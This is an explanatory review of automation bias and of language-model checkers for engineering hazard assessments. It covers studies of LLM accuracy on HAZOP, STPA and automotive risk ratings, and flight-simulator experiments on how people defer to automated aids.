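# Automation bias and automated second checks of expert hazard assessments

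## Hazard assessments, automated checkers and automation bias

A hazard assessment is a structured written judgement of what could go wrong in a system or activity, how severe and how likely it would be, and what guards against it. Engineers write them for chemical plants and aircraft, hospitals for treatments such as radiotherapy, and building contractors for single jobs on a site. A computer program may then read the draft and comment on it. Such a program is a checker, whether it applies fixed rules, classifies images or runs on a language model. Each comment, flag, alert or proposed addition it makes is a suggestion, which the expert can accept or reject.

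Whether the assessment improves depends on how good the suggestions are and how the expert uses them. Research on how people use automated output is older than language models. Studies in aviation and later in medicine found that people often show automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants.

### What the documents contain

Hazard assessments vary widely in how much they record. Memarian, Brooks and Le (2022), in *Obstacles and Solutions to Implementing Job Hazard Analysis in Construction*, collected 30 job hazard analyses, the forms that building crews go through before a task. All 30 had fields for the activity, the hazard and the control. Only 20% had a risk matrix, a grid that turns probability and severity into a level of risk, and the others had no standard way of stating how large a risk was. Process plants keep fuller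 records. The sample worksheet in the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) has columns for the cause of each problem, its consequence, the existing safeguard, the recommended change and the person who must act on it. The guidelines call for recording safeguards even where nothing needs to change, so that nobody later removes one through ignorance.

Four methods come up again and again.

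- In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a plant drawing line by line and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow and pressure, which produces deviations like "no flow" or "reverse flow". For each credible deviation the team writes down causes, consequences and safeguards, and decides whether something has to change.
- In an FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), analysts take each part or process step in turn, ask how it can fail, and trace what the failure would do. They usually score each failure for occurrence, severity and detectability, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores into a risk priority number.
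- A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as a tank overflowing, and works backwards through logic gates to the failures that could produce it. Analysts can attach probabilities to the branches and calculate how likely the event at the top is.
- STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) describes a system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, list four ways this can happen: the controller omits a needed command, gives a harmful one, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.

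FMEA is good at finding single failures but poor at finding combinations of them, while STPA is meant to catch accidents in which no part fails. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

### Why accuracy is hard to score

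Determining whether a checker made a hazard assessment more accurate requires a known correct answer, which hazard analysis lacks. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, gives three reasons: no analysis is ever known to be complete, the right rating depends on context, and competent experts disagree.

An experiment in a London blood-thinner service shows how serious the first problem is. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops there on the same day, with the same facilitators, the same diagram of the work and two matched groups of five staff. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other used a structured "what if" brainstorm and found 61. Fewer than half of the risks on either list had a match on the other, and neither list overlapped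 much with the risks the service already knew about from incident investigations and staff interviews. Because the groups differed as well as the methods, the experiment can't show which caused the gap, but it suggests that a single competent workshop misses a great deal. Potts and colleagues measured overlap rather than accuracy because risks "can never be fully known". Measuring overlap also took judgement. When two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, they agreed only moderately on which risks matched.

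Experts can judge what share of a checker's suggestions are right, but nobody can calculate what share of all the hazards an assessment has found. Claims that one method beats another have the same limitation. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how many scenarios all the methods missed.

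Ratings are no easier to mark as right or wrong. Siddique gives the example of a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia, and each rating is correct for its setting. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, reviewed 62 hazard analyses and warn against comparing risk priority numbers between sites. Among the analyses that used a risk priority number as the threshold for high-risk failures, ten set it below 100 and six set it at 150 or above, so a failure that one department must fix could fall below the threshold in another.

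Siddique asserts that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for one system. Some evidence for this comes from an earlier test, described by Potts and colleagues, in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process of care. The groups mapped the process similarly but identified few of the same risks, and they rated the severity of those shared risks differently. A disagreement between a checker and an engineer therefore doesn't by itself show that either is wrong.

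### Three orders of work

An expert and a machine can divide the work in three ways. In human-first work, the expert commits to a judgement before seeing the machine's output. In machine-first work, the expert sees the output first and edits it. The two can also work independently at the same time, and someone then merges their lists. A second-pass check is human-first, because the checker starts only after the expert has written down a judgement.

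Much of the new software for safety engineers produces a first draft for a person to review. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that generates hazard scenarios from a large collection of aviation incident reports. An analyst then reviews, classifies and accepts each one. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA assistant that has to prompt the engineer for additions, removals or changes after each major part of the analysis, though the engineer still starts from the machine's list.

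Siddique argues against starting there because the first list settles what counts as a relevant hazard. Engineers then check the listed items, which is a bounded task with visible progress, and skimp on the open-ended search for missing ones. Siddique estimates, without measuring it, that checking takes 60 to 70% of the effort. The construction forms suggest that the same problem can occur without a computer. In the sample that Memarian and colleagues collected, managers had filled in 83% of the documents before handing them to the crews. Safety staff said in interviews that forms were often "pencil whipped", or completed without anyone taking in the content.

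Writing the draft first is a kind of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people reason for themselves before they see or accept advice. It keeps the suggestions from influencing the draft, but it doesn't help the expert decide about each suggestion afterwards. Siddique expects judgment to still be distorted at that stage, because engineers will doubt their own findings when the machine's output does not contain them.

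### Automation bias and its relatives

Writers often blur the terms for what can go wrong at that moment. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of mistake, both familiar from flight-simulator experiments. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong automated suggestion despite evidence against it.

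Complacency is checking automation less often than its reliability warrants, whereas automation bias concerns how much weight people give its output. In practice the two occur together. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), traces both to attention and finds complacency mainly where several tasks compete for it. Experts and novices show both. The review also concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which weakens any procedure whose main safeguard is a reminder to be careful. A later review, *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, still lists training as a possible remedy, provided that it teaches users when the tool is reliable.

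Language models may make automation bias more likely because they write fluently and sound confident. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Anchoring is the influence of a first estimate or list on later judgement, and it can occur without automation. When a machine lists the hazards first, its list is the anchor, but when it checks an expert's draft, the draft is the anchor and makes the expert more likely to reject correct changes. An expert can therefore trust a checker too much on one suggestion and too little on another.

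Negative consultation occurs when a person changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing automated advice. Automation bias is one possible cause. Researchers can count such cases only if they recorded the first judgement, which is routine in human-first work. In one study of a computerised diagnostic system, cited in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, clinicians dropped their own correct decisions for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-ray images before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong (9.6 among students). These are net changes, so the number of correct answers lost may be larger, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong.

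### A pump, a tank and three suggestions

Suppose a pump lifts solvent from a drum on the ground to a tank on a platform, through a pipe that enters the tank near its base. An engineer drafts a HAZOP for the pipe. Under "no flow", the engineer notes that someone could close the valve at the tank while the pump is running, and that the pump would then overheat and leak. The engineer recommends a switch that stops the pump when flow is low. The draft also covers high flow and low flow, but omits reverse flow.

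A checker reads the draft and makes three suggestions.

1. Add reverse flow: when the pump stops, solvent can run back down the pipe and overflow the drum. This is right, as the pipe has no non-return valve.
2. Add protection against overfilling the tank. This is wrong, because the tank already has a level switch that stops the pump. A suggestion like this one, which reports a problem where there is none, is a false alarm.
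3. Delete the low-flow switch, because a bypass pipe protects the pump when the valve closes. This is wrong too. The plant removed the bypass last year, and the current drawing shows as much.

The engineer's decisions can have four outcomes:

| | Engineer accepts | Engineer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | The draft gains reverse flow, a real hazard | The gap stays, although the checker pointed it out |
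| Wrong suggestion | The draft gains a needless safeguard (2) or loses a needed one (3) | The draft stays as it was, and the engineer has spent some time |

Only one of the four improves the assessment. Accepting the third suggestion does the most damage, and it is a negative consultation because the engineer had the point right beforehand. It is also a commission error, whether or not the engineer checks the drawing first. An engineer who never opens the drawing is complacent, given that this checker is wrong two times out of three. One who opens it, sees no bypass and still defers to the checker shows only automation bias.

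Rejecting one or two wrong suggestions is harmless. After a few hundred, the engineer may develop alert fatigue, which means paying less attention to alerts because many of them are unhelpful, and may then dismiss the comment about reverse flow along with the rest.

The example also shows why the acceptance rate alone, the share of suggestions that the expert acts on, is not very informative. An engineer who accepts only the first suggestion and one who accepts only the third have both accepted one in three, but the first engineer took all of the right suggestions and none of the wrong ones, while the second took none of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. If an engineer accepts everything, the assessment gains one real hazard and loses one real safeguard. Whether the plant is safer then depends on which matters more, and counting suggestions cannot determine that.

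A fifth outcome is a shared blind spot, a hazard that the expert and the checker both tend to miss. It does not appear in the record of accepted and rejected suggestions. For example, as the pump empties the drum, air has to come in through a vent. If painters tape plastic sheeting over the vent, the pump will pull a vacuum and the drum may buckle. The drawing shows an open vent, the engineer did not think of painters, and none of the three suggestions mentions a covered vent.

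The checker's comments did not say that the vent was safe, but someone who gets three comments back on a draft can easily conclude that the rest is fine. That conclusion is only as reliable as the checker's record on hazards of this sort, which nobody knows without a complete list of hazards. The engineer has made an omission error if they would have found the vent by walking round the drum once more before signing, but skipped the walk because the review was so short. The checker did no harm if the engineer would never have thought of the vent anyway.

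The STPA assistant in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* is instructed to tell the engineer that it may have missed hazards in specific areas it names, and to ask for more. This is better than giving no warning, but the assistant chooses the areas, and a model that overlooks blocked vents is unlikely to list vents.

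## Language models that check engineers' hazard analyses

The checker in the pump example was wrong two times out of three, and real language models have done about as badly when writing HAZOP worksheets on their own. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini the same plant drawing and prompt, then compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' version, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

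Both figures can be true because they measure different things. The similarity score is an F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the machine's text has a match in the reference) and recall (how much of the reference has a match in the machine's text). HAZOP worksheets use a small vocabulary for valves, pumps, pressure and flow, so a wrong entry can closely resemble a right one. Suppose the expert wrote "valve at the tank closes while pump runs, so pump overheats and leaks", and the model wrote the same line with "opens" instead of "closes". Twelve of the 13 words match, so a simple word count gives precision, recall and F1 of 92%. But the valve should be open while the pump runs, so the model's scenario is nonsense. Scoring methods that compare meanings instead of spellings don't help much, because "opens" and "closes" occur in the same contexts.

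The safeguards the models suggested also had a weakness, in that they were heavily weighted towards procedures. For the pump, such a safeguard would be telling an operator to watch the drum instead of fitting a non-return valve, which would work without anyone watching.

### What a validity rate means for the reviewer

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. The share of these that were valid falls within the range for the four models, which is enough to set upper and lower limits on the reviewer's work. The table is based on the illustrative assumptions that checking one scenario against the drawing takes five minutes and that half of the valid scenarios are already in the engineer's draft.

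| Per worksheet of 34.3 scenarios | If 19% are valid | If 37% are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| Wrong suggestions | 27.8 | 21.6 |
| Wrong suggestions for each right one | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Right suggestions that are new to the engineer | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Minutes of checking for each new hazard | 53 | 27 |

The reviewer takes just under three hours to check the whole worksheet, including 108 to 139 minutes on suggestions that turn out to be wrong. Generating the text costs almost nothing by comparison. LLAMA, the cheapest of the four models, produced a worksheet for about one US cent.

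Spending three hours checking the suggestions is worthwhile if one of the new hazards is solvent running back into an open drum, but not if all of them are trivial. Removing the repeats before the engineer sees them would save only 16 to 32 minutes, because most of the time is spent on wrong suggestions. A larger saving has to come from a higher proportion of valid suggestions, or from suggestions that are quicker to check.

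These numbers may understate how well the models would do as a second-pass check. Lee and colleagues had them fill in a whole worksheet from a drawing. A model that comments only where it finds a gap in someone else's draft might make fewer, better suggestions, but their experiment didn't test this.

### Older models and the tests of 2026 models

Much of the evidence comes from models that have since been superseded. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2024), Collier, Gruss and Abrahams ran ChatGPT 3.5 on 4 November 2023. They chose six kinds of consumer product with a record of recalls, among them fire extinguishers, window blinds and bath toys. For each, they asked for failure modes, an FMEA table, ways to reduce the risks, and advice for designers, users and regulators. They surveyed product safety professionals about the answers. The professionals preferred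 the brainstorming to the advice, which they found too generic and occasionally outlandish. Other models that Collier and colleagues tried had similar strengths and weaknesses.

That pattern makes a language model better suited to checking work than to writing it. A list of possible hazards can be useful even if half of it is wrong, as long as someone competent sorts it, but advice to a regulator has to be right as it stands.

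In an early test on STPA, Stravroula and colleagues found that about half of GPT-4's outputs were correct, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The tool in that test gave GPT-4 one control action at a time, without information about the wider system. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a picture of the whole control structure and the lists of losses and hazards, and they report a high degree of accuracy.

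However, their test case came from Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook, so GPT-4o's training data may well have included the worked answer. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a critical slide presentation, raises the same objection to six tests of whether models can reproduce existing human-written safety arguments or criticisms of them. The examples were older than the models' training cut-off. They were also small cases from academic papers and left out much of what real safety assurance needs.

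Even a tool that is right half the time can give its reader too much to check, because STPA generates many items from each control action. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe control action can have four types of loss scenario. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* makes the model fill in all four possibilities for every control action or explain why one doesn't apply. This keeps the model from skipping possibilities, but the tool also produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system with models from five vendors. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need about 15 hours to check 183 of them.

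The largest test of 2026 models concerns cars. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all involving one malfunction, unintended drive force or torque. They tested nine models on these cases, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model received a driving scenario that specified the road, the weather, the speeds and the other people present. It had to describe the hazardous event and rate it for exposure, severity and controllability (how well the people involved could still avoid harm). A lookup table in ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard, converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest outcome, QM, means that ordinary quality management is enough.

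The models rated risk badly. The best macro-F1 for the safety level was 0.261 out of 1. This score averages the F1 for each level, so rare levels count as much as common ones. The best accuracy was 53%, but QM is so common in the data that a model can raise its accuracy by answering QM too often. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them wrongly reduce cases to QM more often. This is the most dangerous mistake, because an engineer who accepted the rating would drop safety requirements that the car needs. Across the nine models, the share of cases wrongly reduced to QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%, and for level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

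Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better at exploring hazards than at rating them, but their scores suggest that this overstates how well the models explore. They had another language model grade the descriptions against the engineers' references, after confirming on a sample that its grades tracked those of certified engineers. With worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. None scored above 0.2 for the causal chain that leads to the hazardous event, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to scenario details that the models left out. The models were newer than those in the HAZOP study and the cases came from real industry, but the result was much the same, with plausible text and engineering that was often wrong.

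The benchmark suggests that an engineer should treat a checker's proposed hazards as candidates and give little weight to its ratings. It covers one malfunction, so it can't show how 2026 models would perform on a chemical plant.

### Systems that review a person's work

In all of these tests, a model writes the analysis. Fewer projects begin with something a person has written. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (Shentu and Trapp, 2026) proposes a "co-pilot" for fault trees, on the view that the analyst should still lead the analysis. Two groups work on safety cases, also called assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Each has a top claim that rests on smaller claims and finally on evidence. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to generate objections to such arguments,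 and *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses them to generate full reviews. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes an adversarial reviewer for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task such as isolating a leaking steam generator.

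| System | What the checker receives | What it returns | Who judged it | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shentu and Trapp | An existing fault tree | New sub-causes | A demonstration on a lane-keeping system | No rate |
| Viger and colleagues | A safety case | Objections that state what is wrong, where and why | Developers of two real cases, then eight practitioners | 25% confirmed by developers, about 32% added by practitioners |
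| Yu and colleagues | A safety case and a set of formal review rules | Problems and suggested fixes | The researchers, with scores for coherence, usefulness and informativeness | Quality scores instead of a rate |
| Hildebrandt | One stage of a draft analysis and its approved sources | Challenges to specific items | Nobody yet | Untested |

Only the objections have an acceptance rate. Viger and colleagues produced 171 of them for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own beam. The developers of each case confirmed 25% of the objections, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or real errors. A later talk on the same work, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), also described a study in which eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases. They added about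 32% of the objections to their cases and found the tool especially useful as a "sanity check after a first pass".

Few of the objections were rejected because they were made up outright. Viger reports that about 5% of all objections were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair, but only about 52% gave concrete information on all three of what, where and why. A typical weak objection to the cruise control called the effectiveness of its "black box" radar and machine learning uncertain, but did not identify the claim that this uncertainty would undermine.

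It is less clear whether the experts accepted the right objections. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-examined the scores that two expert reviewers had given each part of each objection, from 0 for absent to 2 for specific and reasonable. On the "why" part of the cruise-control objections, the reviewers gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases (56%). If they had each given the same mix of scores at random, they would have agreed in about 57% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of the objections to either safety case was 0.44.

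The two reviewers gave the top score about equally often, one to 55 of those 75 objections and the other to 50, but they disagreed about which objections deserved it. New reviewers could therefore produce a similar overall acceptance rate of 25 or 32% even if they accepted quite different objections. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to grade new objections automatically, using the objections on which the two reviewers agreed, and report an average F1 of 0.84. Such a program can learn the reviewers' shared standards, but it can't determine which reviewer was right when they disagreed.

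Viger argues that made-up objections are fairly safe because they create false doubt instead of false confidence, which leads to too much caution. This is right for a single objection, since a tool that only raises doubts will rarely persuade an engineer to delete a working safeguard, as the third suggestion in the pump example did. But Viger doesn't account for alert fatigue or the false reassurance that a short list of comments can give.

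A checker is most useful when it finds what the engineer would have missed. In the practitioners' study, about 23% of the objections came only from people and about 30% only from the model. Lawani, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Of Human Point Of Work Risk Assessment*, found a similar split when 25 construction management students and ChatGPT separately assessed the same building task. Of the 30 types of hazard they identified between them, 11 were on both lists, 10 only on the students' and 9 only on ChatGPT's.

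Those counts allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both lists missed, by the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. ChatGPT found 11 of the students' 21 hazards, or 52%. If the two searches were independent, it should also have found about 52% of all the hazards. It listed 20, so the total would be about 38, and both lists would have missed about eight. The real number missed is probably higher, because some hazards are easier to find than others, which makes two lists overlap more than they would if the searches were independent. The estimate also assumes that every listed hazard is real.

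The other two review systems are more informative about design than about results. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review safety cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models found and described some real problems, but they also made things up and often wrote comments too generic to help a developer. Human reviewers also have trouble with safety cases, which for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu and colleagues note that reviewers faced with this much material may check the presentation but not the argument. Reviewers also tend to know less about the system than the people who built it, and a model that reads only the safety case has the same handicap. The pump checker, for example, had no information about the removed bypass.

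Hildebrandt proposes using a language model as a reviewer and restricting what it may claim. The reviewer must cite the exact item it challenges and state whether the problem is missing evidence, misuse of the method, an unsupported inference or an unresolved judgement. It also has a standing instruction to list every claim about the plant that the supplied sources don't support. Engineers should be able to check such comments more quickly, since they can look up one document instead of redoing the analysis. Hildebrandt would use the reviewer at five points, from defining the human failure to wording the final report, but warns that several copies of one model can share blind spots and still create false confidence.

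An earlier experiment shows why the method needs such close checking. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 invent two nuclear accident scenarios and analyse the operators' actions in them. Two experts in the method found the scenarios technically coherent but the analysis unusable. It skipped the required task analysis, split up actions that analysts normally treat together, and borrowed terms from other methods. A checker could catch such faults by comparing the draft with the method's rules, but would need knowledge of the plant to judge whether the crew could act in time.

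### When the machine writes the first draft

Machine-first work has more momentum because it promises to save time. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory used a Microsoft drafting tool running GPT-4o to write one chapter of a nuclear safety document. The chapter described a test facility for reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed it.

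The analysts found that the chapter described a 600-megawatt reactor and included boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other kinds of reactor. It also contained leftover prompt instructions and scraps of conversation between the tool's AI agents. Even so, the analysts thought the chapter was an acceptable start and estimated that it could save about half the time needed to write the document by hand, though nobody timed the work. The report later describes this estimate as a "demonstrated" reduction, and Sinha Roy and colleagues expect newer models to save more than half.

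Newer models produced better text. The team had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write one section of the chapter from the same prompt format, and scored the results from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3, and Claude scored 5 on all four. The Microsoft tool gave the building's permitted leak rate as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, nearly double the correct figure of 5,500, which GPT-5.2 and Claude both gave.

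Even a draft with a perfect score can contain something to check. In the passage that the team quotes to illustrate Claude's technical detail, the reactor protection system acts on a vote of two out of four channels, but the passage then describes only three, A, B and C. There may be a fourth channel elsewhere, or the design documents may be inconsistent, so an analyst should ask. As drafts improve, more of the remaining errors resemble this mismatch and fewer resemble the 600-megawatt reactor.

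The Idaho analysts knew that a machine had written the chapter, and their job was to find fault with it. People behave differently when a machine's draft helps them finish their own work. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students try to make an AI shopping assistant fail, for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with help from three AI agents. One agent proposed lines of attack, another judged whether the assistant had failed, and the third drafted the report. The students submitted 150 of the 160 machine-drafted reports without changing a word.

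The students also deferred to the detector. It flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges in which students had help, and in 264 of those the student recorded the same type of failure. By the study's count, only 51 of the 310 attacks succeeded, so at least 224 of the flags were on exchanges that did not count as successes. The detector may have used a looser standard than the study did. Some students noticed that it flagged too many failures, and one complained that it "wanted to over report".

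With the AI agents' help, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and students tried a wider range of attacks. Twenty-four students said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had otherwise, while six said the suggestions anchored them. The agents seem to have improved the search for failures while the students did less of the judging. A hazard analysis needs both search and judgment, which is an argument for using a model to widen the search after the engineer has first searched independently.

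Safety engineers would probably edit more than these students did. Most of the students had never done this kind of testing, they had 12 minutes, and a wrong report would harm no one. The students also saw the detector's verdict before entering their own, so the data can't show how many would have reached the same verdict alone.

### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which safety engineers write a hazard analysis, receive an automated check and revise their own draft. The study of eight practitioners comes closest, but Viger describes no comparison group. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering published between 2023 and 2026. Twenty-six of these discuss the idea without fully implementing it. Gangopadhyay and colleagues criticise the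 field for testing on small or public cases and for leaving the expert's role unclear.

Studies usually have a model generate an analysis and experts grade it. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, did this for a portable water production system, with more elaborate prompts than most. Gangopadhyay and colleagues want future studies to use unpublished cases and to measure duplicates, unsupported claims and review effort along with correctness. Measuring review effort would replace the five minutes assumed in the workload table with an observed figure. These studies would still not show what engineers do to their own documents after reading the comments.

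None of these studies measured how often an engineer dropped a correct entry because of a comment. The existing acceptance rates combine right and wrong suggestions, so a trial would have to keep the first draft and compare it with the final one. This gap matters little for a tool that only raises objections, but it matters a great deal for one that proposes deletions or new ratings, because the models in the car benchmark often rated serious cases as QM.

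A study that compares drafts from before and after the check also needs a comparison group that spends the same time rereading without the checker. Engineers who reread their own work a day later will find some omissions without help, and a before-and-after comparison alone would attribute those finds to the checker.

Researchers could partly make up for the lack of an answer key by using cases with known faults. Hildebrandt suggests testing prompts on cases with a known trap, such as a missing procedure excerpt that the model should report as a gap. To test engineers, researchers could introduce faults into a plant drawing, for instance by removing a non-return valve, and count how many each group finds. This would cover only the kinds of fault the researchers had thought of, so they would probably miss a covered vent too.

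## Flight-simulator experiments on automation bias

Researchers who script the events in a flight simulator know the correct response to each one, so they can count how often a person errs by relying on an automated aid. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka details the procedure and scores in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on the same research.

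### An aid that failed 12 times in 100

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention, while also watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge went into its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events.

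Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always accurate.

Both groups saw the same gauges and map, and received no prompt, during the six events that the aid failed to announce. The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41%), and those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Boredom or a difficult task would have affected both groups, so the difference must come from having an aid during the rest of the flight. The experiment is therefore better evidence of reliance than a simple count of mistakes.

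The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison group because the other students had no aid to follow.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.7 for the others. Skitka reports enough of the scores to work out the rest by subtraction:

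| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a right directive | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

Each right directive added about 0.13 correct responses, and each failure removed about 0.52. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20% of events, compared with 12% in the experiment. This estimate is rough, partly because the scoring leniently counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it. The unaided group's perfect score in the third row may also only mean that they had no wrong directive to follow.

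The language models that wrote HAZOP worksheets were wrong 63 to 81% of the time, far beyond that break-even point. Engineers who knew this would presumably defer to such a checker less than the students deferred to their aid. But the students relied on their aid too much even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who said afterwards that it had let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (correlation 0.66).

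### Pilots, crews, training and accountability

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits made both kinds of error too. Some of these pilots later "remembered" cues that they would have expected to see but that were not there. An engineer who sincerely reports checking a suggestion against the drawing could be mistaken in the same way.

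Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change their error rates. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say so. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), however, that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Perhaps the pilots already felt responsible, so making them accountable added little.

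Adding a second crew member did not reduce automation bias. Skitka's team had 144 students fly the simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. The co-pilot helped to watch for events while working through multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives, and neither figure depended on whether they had a partner. Two people who share a job may each try less hard, and the multiplication problems may have distracted the co-pilots. A parallel study with professional pilots also found that the bias persisted in two-person crews.

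The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group of students learned that they could check the aid's directives, and a second learned that they must. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and none of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect on either kind of error.

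*Check the box!* reports a similar result for hiring software. Participants chose between job applicants with the help of an automated system. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them about system errors and others about their own responsibility. In the first task, those told about errors clicked an average of 22 times in a detailed view of the data, compared with 15 in the responsibility group and 12 in the control group. They also spent longer in that view but less time on the level above it, so the warning seems to have changed where they looked more than how long they looked.

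People could make commission errors because they don't look at the other evidence, or because they look at it but give it too little weight. To separate these explanations, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft with a failing engine. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. For each of 18 decisions, the students read how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly followed whichever was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. As a group, the students showed no automation bias when both pieces of evidence were in front of them, though some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

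That suggests the simulator errors came mainly from failing to look. However, imagining an engine failure is much easier than watching gauges while flying, and the later accountability study concluded that believing the aid had better judgement also contributed to commission errors.

### Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains omission errors, commission errors and complacency together, as results of how people distribute their attention:

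1. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one that the automation is handling. How much less depends on the workload, on how reliable and consistent the automation has been, and on the person's own attitude to machines.
2. The person then stops looking at the underlying information, or looks at it without taking it in.
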